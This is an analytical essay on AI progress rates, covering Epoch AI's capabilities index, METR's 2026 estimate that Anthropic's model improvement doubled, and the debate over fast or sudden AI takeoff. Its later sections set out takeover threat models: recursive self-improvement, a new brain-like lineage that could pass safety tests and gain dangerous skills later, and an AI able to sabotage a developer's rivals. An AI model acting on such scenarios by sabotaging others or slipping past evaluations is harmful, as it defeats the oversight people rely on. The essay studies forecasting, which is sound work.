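Individual tests of AI now stop being useful because models soon score close to the maximum. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines dozens of tests into its Capabilities Index, which requires at least four scores for each model. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) scores 150.

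The record on this index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. Another of the group's analyses separates other LLMs from *reasoning models*, which are trained, largely by rewarding correct answers, to work through a problem at length before replying. Since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

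The first reasoning models also brought a small jump. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 when the previous record was 130.0. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 13 months, but it came after less than three, so the jump was equal to about ten months of progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the speed-up is real. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each forecast the following months. On three of four measures, the best forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with the reasoning-model line two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

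Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and the data cover only about a year before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

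The slope of a trend also depends on where we start measuring. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and fifteen months later the record was only 130. A trend measured from just after GPT-4 will therefore look shallow, much as growth in disk density looks slow if we start in the 1980s.

### Anthropic's models in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of a second speed-up. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

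Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR's main estimate is that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

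The internal models help distinguish a jump from a change in slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone are compatible with a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the internal models makes that reading hard to defend. Todd said that settling the matter would take later evidence of this kind, though these models add only a few more months.

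METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Its researchers guess that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, and think that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has risen by 90 per cent, AI would account for roughly 70 percentage points of that. People at Anthropic still run the research and mostly use AI as an assistant.

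Anthropic's staff reported a much bigger effect. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. We would expect the company to speed up less than its employees if the parts of AI research are complements, because the slowest parts would hold back the rest.

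The twofold figure warrants caution because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

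The table collects the estimates.

| Measure | Approximate date of change | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, all record models | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Epoch's index, reasoning models against others | September 2024 | 2.3 |
| METR's task lengths, Epoch's estimate | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| METR's task lengths, doubling every 3.5 months instead of 7 | 2024 | 2 |
| Anthropic's index, its own models | October 2025 | 1.9 |
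| Anthropic's index, all companies' models | October 2025 | 1.4 |

Epoch's own scores give a rough check on the last two rows. The record rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.3 in October 2025, about 13 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 then raised it to 174 in November 2026, about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times the earlier rate. The 174 figure is the current record given by Globaia, which republishes Epoch's data.

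METR's baseline begins at about the time of Epoch's first change of pace, so the two speed-ups barely overlap. If both are real, the current pace is 2.7 to 3.6 times that of 2022 and 2023. Progress in DNA sequencing and magnetic disks sped up by about as much, but only for a few years each. Neither of the AI speed-ups came with a jump of even one year.

### One lineage or several

Reasoning models are transformers with an extra stage of training, so under the rule they belong to the same lineage as earlier chatbots. Alexander's tree gives chain of thought its own branch, but it is the most recent one. The speed-up of 2024 was therefore a slope change within a lineage, as when IBM changed the sensor in its disk drives. The second speed-up probably was too, since METR attributes most of it to a change in how people do the research. Nobody outside the companies can be sure, because Anthropic,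 OpenAI and Google no longer publish the full designs of their best models, and METR could not publish details of what drove the gains.

The transformer's main rivals revive the recurrent network. A *state-space model*, such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, carries a fixed-size summary through the text, as an LSTM does, but its equations can be computed in parallel across the whole text during training. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with its square as in ordinary attention, so the advantage should be greatest on long documents.

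Developers have mostly combined attention and recurrence. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, released in February 2026, mixes attention with recurrent layers. Its larger version scored 147.2 on Epoch AI's index. In the same week, the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax released models that scored 146.2 and 146.8. MiniMax had tried a hybrid design and gone back to full attention in 2025. The three scores are too close to separate, which suggests that the hybrid design has little effect on performance. Its benefit is that it processes long texts with less computation, which the index does not measure.

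All three were about eight to ten months behind the record, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, another hybrid, was well over a year behind when it came out in June 2026. These gaps are weak evidence against hybrids, because the leading companies also spend far more on training. No record holder in Epoch's list is publicly known to use a design other than the transformer.

Other rivals are harder to compare. Diffusion language models draft a whole passage and then revise it repeatedly instead of writing one word after another, but most of them use a transformer to make the revisions. LeCun left Meta in 2025 to start a company that builds systems meant to predict how the world will change, rather than the next word of a text. An index of question-answering and programming tests would be a poor measure of such a system's progress, even if it were improving quickly. Someone looking for the next lineage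 would need to track each candidate on measures that suit it, as an observer in 1910 would have had to track the range of aeroplanes as well as the speed of ships.

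## What the record implies for AI takeoff

People who bring the history of technology into the debate about takeoff mostly use it to argue that AI will pass human ability gradually. Their argument has three premises:

1. Technologies that receive heavy investment rarely jump on the measures people are trying to improve.
2. AI receives heavy investment.
3. The arrival of AGI is a point on a measure that people are trying to improve.

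If all three are true, AI should reach and pass human ability without a jump. How long that would take is still uncertain, because progress can be very fast without jumps.

### Testing the premises

The historical evidence that funded technologies rarely jump is stronger than the evidence that they improve at a steady pace. Large, robust jumps were rare even among the cases AI Impacts collected while looking for them. But the rates of improvement in DNA sequencing and magnetic disks tripled or quadrupled while both were well funded. AI also improves so fast that it could make an alarming leap without reaching even the threshold of ten years' progress at the previous rate.

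AI receives heavy investment, but nearly all of the money goes to LLMs. If AGI comes from another lineage, that money may do as little to smooth its arrival as spending on ocean liners did to prevent the jump of 1919. One participant in the takeoff debate argued that a slow start makes the later jump larger, because few people work on a new approach while it is still worse than the old one, which leaves plenty of easy gains for when everyone switches. A gradualist replied that as a field grows, the scale at which new approaches can suddenly appear shrinks relative to the field. An apparent jump would then mostly mean that a private team had put in something like 20 person-years before announcing anything.

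People disagree most about whether AGI lies on a measure that anyone is improving directly. AI companies try to make useful products, but gradualists often point to smooth curves for something else, such as how well a model predicts text. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ, which people can measure only vaguely, triples every year. The tripling from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about a benchmark, while the tripling from 66 to 200 changes all of society.

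Yudkowsky objected that nobody knows which text-prediction score corresponds to the ability to invent a superweapon, so a smooth curve of such scores doesn't help predict that ability. Christiano replied that he would also forecast smooth progress in things people care about, such as the number of jobs AI does or the money it earns, and that Yudkowsky should propose a better measure if he thought those were the wrong ones.

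AI Impacts gives a theoretical reason to expect value for money to rise more smoothly than technical performance. Suppose a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gun makers could charge nearly a hundred times as much for it, so they would be willing to spend up to that amount to make one. Bullet speed would jump, but the price would rise so much that value for money would not jump. The first nuclear weapons roughly fit this pattern, since they cost at least as much as TNT for the same energy. But the argument assumes that gun makers know where the threshold is. If nobody knows how good an AI has to be to run a company or overpower a government, nobody can work out in advance what reaching that point is worth.

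### The eightfold speed-up

Kwa turned the gradualist argument into a calculation about the forecast in *A Bear Case*, in which a catastrophe follows within about a year of the discovery that replaces LLMs. Kwa took 2033 as the date, eight years after the exchange. If AI makes little progress towards takeover in the meantime, the final year has to bring about as much progress as the trend would have brought in all eight:

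slope ratio = years of trend progress still needed ÷ years in which it happens = 8 ÷ 1 = 8

When transformers replaced LSTMs, by contrast, the trend in predicting text became less than twice as steep.

The ratio of 8 depends on how long the catastrophe takes and how much progress it requires. If it took two years instead of one, the ratio would be 4, about what DNA sequencing reached for a few years after 2007. The ratio would also be 4 if LLMs covered half the distance before they stalled, and it would be higher than 8 if takeover needed more than eight years of progress at the old rate.

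Ruthenis's scenario does not count as a jump under the ten-year rule, because eight years of progress in one year would put AI only seven years ahead of its trend. An eightfold increase in the rate of progress is extreme but has precedents. The fall in the cost of computing sped up about 19-fold around the Second World War, and the airspeed record rose about eight times as fast after 1956 as it had before. Governments were spending heavily on military jets at the time, so the airspeed record is evidence against the view that funded fields never change pace so much.

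Kwa forecast that if AGI arrived around 2033 and needed a big innovation, a design of moderately different lineage would probably appear in 2027, overtake transformers in 2029, and then make AI improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast. By METR's estimates, progress at Anthropic has since sped up by about that much, without any known change of lineage. This supports Kwa's view of how large a single change of pace tends to be. But such changes multiply, so three doublings in a row, each of ordinary size, would make progress eight times as fast.

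### From 24 per cent to under 5 per cent

Shah accepted the 24 per cent from Sempere's survey as a field's chance of a big jump at some point in its history, but put the chance of a huge jump just as AI reaches human level far below 5 per cent. He had four reasons:

- The jump has to come at one particular place on the curve, and a field has many other places to jump.
- AI is about sixty years old and many people work on it, so they have probably found most of the easy big gains.
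- Nobody can point to anything that should cause a jump, whereas people could perhaps have predicted nuclear weapons and spaceflight from the physics.
- The jump in question is much larger than most of those on Sempere's list. Shah compared it to a first city-destroying bomb that also destroys the Earth.

Shah did not put numbers on the separate steps, but a rough calculation shows how much the first one lowers the probability. If the history of AI lasts a hundred years and a jump is equally likely at any time, the chance that it falls within the five years around human-level AI is 24 per cent × 5 ÷ 100, or 1.2 per cent. To get to 5 per cent, we would have to count any jump within a window of about twenty years.

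Sempere's own adjustment for AI, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, was less optimistic. Drawing on forecasting experience and admitting that the method was unprincipled, Sempere estimated a 30 per cent chance that AI would ever make a large robust jump and, if it does, a chance of about 2 per cent each year. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 3 per cent in any five-year period and between 5 and 6 per cent in a decade.

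Both calculations assume that a jump is no more likely when human-level AI arrives than at any other time. But if AGI depends on one missing discovery, the jump and the arrival of AGI are the same event, and it makes no sense to spread the probability over a century. If we give that view a 10 per cent chance of being right, and assume that the discovery would certainly bring a jump, the overall chance of a jump when AGI arrives is about 11 per cent, nearly all of it from the missing discovery. To stay under 5 per cent, we would have to give the view less than about a 4 per cent chance. Shah's figure left out the possibility that his model was wrong, so he may have been less confident overall than the figure suggests.

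Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, by which he meant that world output would double within a single year without first having doubled within a four-year period. World output was then doubling about every 25 years. A takeoff could be fast in this sense by accelerating smoothly but very quickly, so his estimate is not the probability of a jump.

### Is general intelligence a special case?

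Bensinger and Yudkowsky thought that the base rate was the wrong place to start. Bensinger compared using it to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it might not have your book because most shops don't sell books. General intelligence has already let one species take over the world. Bensinger argued that anyone who knows a project aims to reproduce general intelligence can learn very little from a list of technologies with other aims, such as steam engines and telescopes.

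Shah did not think this justified departing from the base rate, because he saw no reason to regard the human brain as different in kind from existing neural networks. In his view, reaching human-level ability would mean passing one point on a scale, much like building the first bridge longer than ten metres.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that it is a special point comes from evolution. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step changed little, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships.

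Christiano answered that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve their abilities in both. Scott Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to hire any salespeople. Its sales will leap when it hires some, but few companies would miss such an easy gain for years. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so Christiano expected them to find the equivalent gains as they go along.

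This answer seems good enough that the comparison with chimpanzees should count for little. Yudkowsky himself accepted that progress should look somewhat different when people are aiming at generality. But Christiano's reply assumes that AI companies can see which improvements are available. Engineers who don't understand what makes human thought general could miss a simple improvement for a long time, however much their company wanted it.

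Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a near-term question on which their views would give different odds, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this a little more likely than Christiano did. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because the two had disagreed only a little and the question was about mathematics contests, not takeoff.

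### Byrnes's sudden new lineage

Ruthenis preferred to reason directly about how an AGI would work. The most detailed attempt to do this is by Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes expects that LLMs will never become AGI and that a very different learning algorithm will replace them, probably within 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes thinks the new lineage will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to AGI to being far better than humans at almost everything. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superhuman AI, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects it to take two years at most, and possibly less than a week if it all happens in one training run. Training could take about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest LLM of 2022, and perhaps only a single gaming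 chip.

The brain is the evidence that such an algorithm exists. Byrnes holds that the human cortex is a more or less uniform learning system, made of about 100 million repeating units, and that nobody knows how it works. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet the cortex has learned farming, science and rocketry without any redesign.

Byrnes expects the gap to be short because of how he thinks the algorithm would learn. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so anything that could block it from becoming superhuman would already have blocked it from doing useful intellectual work. Byrnes also argues that gradualists have to name a bottleneck that would hold the system back for years after it became impressive,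 and he sees no candidate.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made many years earlier are rare in technologies with huge profit potential. The exceptions listed include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Nobody knew enough physics to make a chain reaction much sooner, and Byrnes thinks people may likewise be missing some piece of understanding about learning.

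Another of Byrnes's examples is now out of date. Byrnes cited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, as a valuable discovery that people had failed to make simply because it was hard. It carried a $1 million prize. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

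The proof weakens Byrnes's case in several places. Byrnes had argued that spending billions of dollars might not have solved the problem. Companies did spend billions, though on AI in general, and the problem was solved. Byrnes had also suggested that the proof might seem elegant in hindsight, like the core of intelligence. The proof is enormous, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all of it, although a much shorter one may follow. A rival draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI is 900 pages long, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and mathematicians are still checking it.

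The proof most weakens Byrnes's expectation that LLMs will remain research tools like Google or a programming library. Alpöge says that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages of about six weeks' work. An LLM that can do this might also help find the next lineage, which would make the discovery part of a general acceleration of AI research. Byrnes replies that the dangerous part comes after the discovery, whoever makes it. Understanding AI warns that the skill behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

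The human brain still shows that a better learning algorithm than today's is possible, but it doesn't show that the last stretch of development will be short. A long reply posted under Byrnes's essay focuses on this second point. It argues that LLMs also have a simple core, which someone could explain in about 30 pages, but that getting from there to today's models took years of research. An inefficient version of the new algorithm would come first, and its makers could combine it with LLMs or with imitation to make it useful sooner. The reply predicts that more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman AI on a gaming chip, someone would use a huge cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research.

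Byrnes and the reply also draw different lessons from AlphaZero. Byrnes points out that reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, while going far beyond it took very little. The reply estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman would still take 30 to 300 times as much compute. The compute used to train notable models has been growing about fourfold a year, so a lineage already using the largest clusters would need roughly two and a half to four years to get that much more. If a lineage first reached human level on a handful of chips, companies could supply the increase almost at once from data centres they already own. The length of Byrnes's gap therefore depends a lot on how much compute the first human-level version needs, which nobody can infer from the history of other technologies.

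### How soon a new lineage might come

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, estimates the date of the next big advance with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted so far. Suppose we are equally likely to be living at any point between the last advance and the next one. If *a* years have passed since the last one, then

chance that the next comes within *t* years = t ÷ (a + t)

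If a years have passed since the last advance, the chance of another equally important one is 25 per cent within a ÷ 3 years and 50 per cent within a years. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so there is a 25 per cent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 per cent chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25 per cent chance within about five years and a 50 per cent chance within about sixteen.

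| Within | Advance as big as the transformer | Advance as big as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 6% |
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 25 years | 74% | 61% |

The estimate is good enough to answer sceptics who infer that AGI must be far off if it needs a new paradigm. It doesn't depend much on Lindy's law, because a constant yearly chance with an average wait of nine years would also give a 25 per cent chance within about two and a half years. Alexander acknowledges that later advances may be harder to find, but thinks the growing number of researchers at least makes up for it.

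The figures are much higher than the record of other industries would lead us to expect. In the markets Sood and Tellis studied, a new principle took over in 1 to 1.8 per cent of years, or about 3 to 5 per cent of three-year periods. Part of the gap arises because Alexander counts advances as exciting as the transformer. The transformer was a mixed case under the rule for lineages, and it did not have to beat an incumbent as strong as today's LLMs. The estimate is also based on one person's list of landmarks.

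Even if the next lineage arrives early, it may or may not bring a jump. Alexander expects progress to continue at the old rate, but one argument in the same essay suggests it could speed up. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which companies would not have to repeat. At the recent rate, training compute grows more than a thousandfold in five years. A new lineage that went through the same increase in one year would improve much faster than transformers did at the same stage, and in the crossover model a faster challenger produces a sharper bend.

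### When AI does the research

None of the technologies in these historical collections did its own research. Computers helped engineers design better computers, but the engineers did not think any faster. *A prior for technological discontinuities* acknowledges that Sempere's estimates might apply only while humans do the research. Yudkowsky uses Moore's law to illustrate the problem. If the researchers who design chips thought a million times as fast, they would do a year and a half of thinking in 47 seconds, and there would be no reason to expect chips to keep doubling every year and a half.

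AI Impacts answers that feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else, so we need a special reason to expect this one to. Economists have a simple model that shows what the reason would have to be. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that the same chips do more work as A rises:

growth rate of A = k × effort^λ ÷ A^β

Here λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, effort rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes k × A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

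The DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues reports estimates of the ratio λ ÷ β. For computer chess, which has the best data, the estimate is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For other kinds of software the typical estimate is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. If λ is 1, a ratio of 0.83 means that each doubling of efficiency would take about 15 per cent longer than the one before. With a ratio of 1.2, each would take about 11 per cent less time, and if the first took six months, the curve would reach infinity in about four and a half years. Real limits would stop it well before then, and the need to run experiments on scarce chips would slow it down. Both ratios are consistent with the data, so the estimates don't settle whether progress would slow down or accelerate.

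Neither case contains a jump in the strict sense, since each improvement is only slightly faster than the last. Either might still appear to contain one, because a large enough change of slope looks like a jump when there are gaps between data points. With one record a year, progress at more than 11 times the old pace would pass the ten-year threshold for a jump without any break in the underlying process.

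Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so people will see the acceleration build up. Yudkowsky objected that the gap could be five days. He compared this to a nuclear pile, which behaves very differently when each neutron produces 1.001 new ones than when it produces 0.999. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI's help with research that people still direct, so the mediocre stage has already lasted for months. That favours Christiano, although it doesn't show how much longer the stage will last.

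It is hard to tell how far along that stage AI is. METR (2026) notes that people have reported many AI contributions to difficult optimisation problems, including entries in the nanoGPT speedrun, which is Kwa's example of progress by small human steps. But these contributions are difficult to compare with human effort, and people mostly report the successes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements to LLMs, such as the transformer, helped more at larger amounts of compute. This is weak evidence that past rates of improvement are a poor guide to future ones. Forethought thinks the same fact could support an argument either for or against an explosion.

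### Warning time and who leads

The four combinations of lineage and pace would give people different amounts of warning and favour different leaders.

| | Smooth improvement | Sudden improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Same lineage** | Each model gives a preview of the next; the companies with the most compute probably lead | People know the kind of system but not the date; whichever leading company makes the leap pulls ahead |
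| **Different lineage** | Years of warning for anyone who tracks the challenger while it is still worse; existing leaders can switch, but newcomers have a chance | Little or no warning; a small group might lead |

Astral Codex Ten explains that if AI takeoff is smooth, governments and companies can test systems slightly below human ability and learn from the results. No single developer would control the outcome, so competition and politics would matter a lot. If takeoff is sudden, any safety method has to be ready before human-level AI exists, and whoever builds it first may have no competitors.

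Gradual progress can still surprise people who aren't following it. One commenter on Sempere's survey asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. European shipbuilders could see each small improvement, but the Aztecs saw the result all at once. Similarly, a new kind of AI might improve steadily for years while only a few researchers work on it, then surprise everyone else.

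A change of lineage matters even when performance improves smoothly, because it affects whether people can reuse what they have learned. Companies have built their tests and safeguards around LLMs. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to keep learning after training, so it could fail a test for a dangerous skill and acquire that skill later. People might then anticipate such a system and still lack good ways to check it.

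Smooth progress can also give one developer a large lead if it is fast enough. If a company is three months ahead of its rivals and progress becomes eight times faster, its lead grows to two years of progress at the old pace. Rivals can still reach the leader's current level in three months if the leader does nothing to stop them. That might be enough protection if the product is an ordinary one, but not if it is an AI that can sabotage the leader's rivals.

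A sudden new lineage would not necessarily favour today's leaders. Byrnes expects that once people know the method, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train such a system. In that case, watching a few giant data centres would be a poor way to find out who was building one. But if the method needs enormous compute, the current leaders could adopt it within months and keep their position, much as disk-drive makers entered flash memory through acquisitions.
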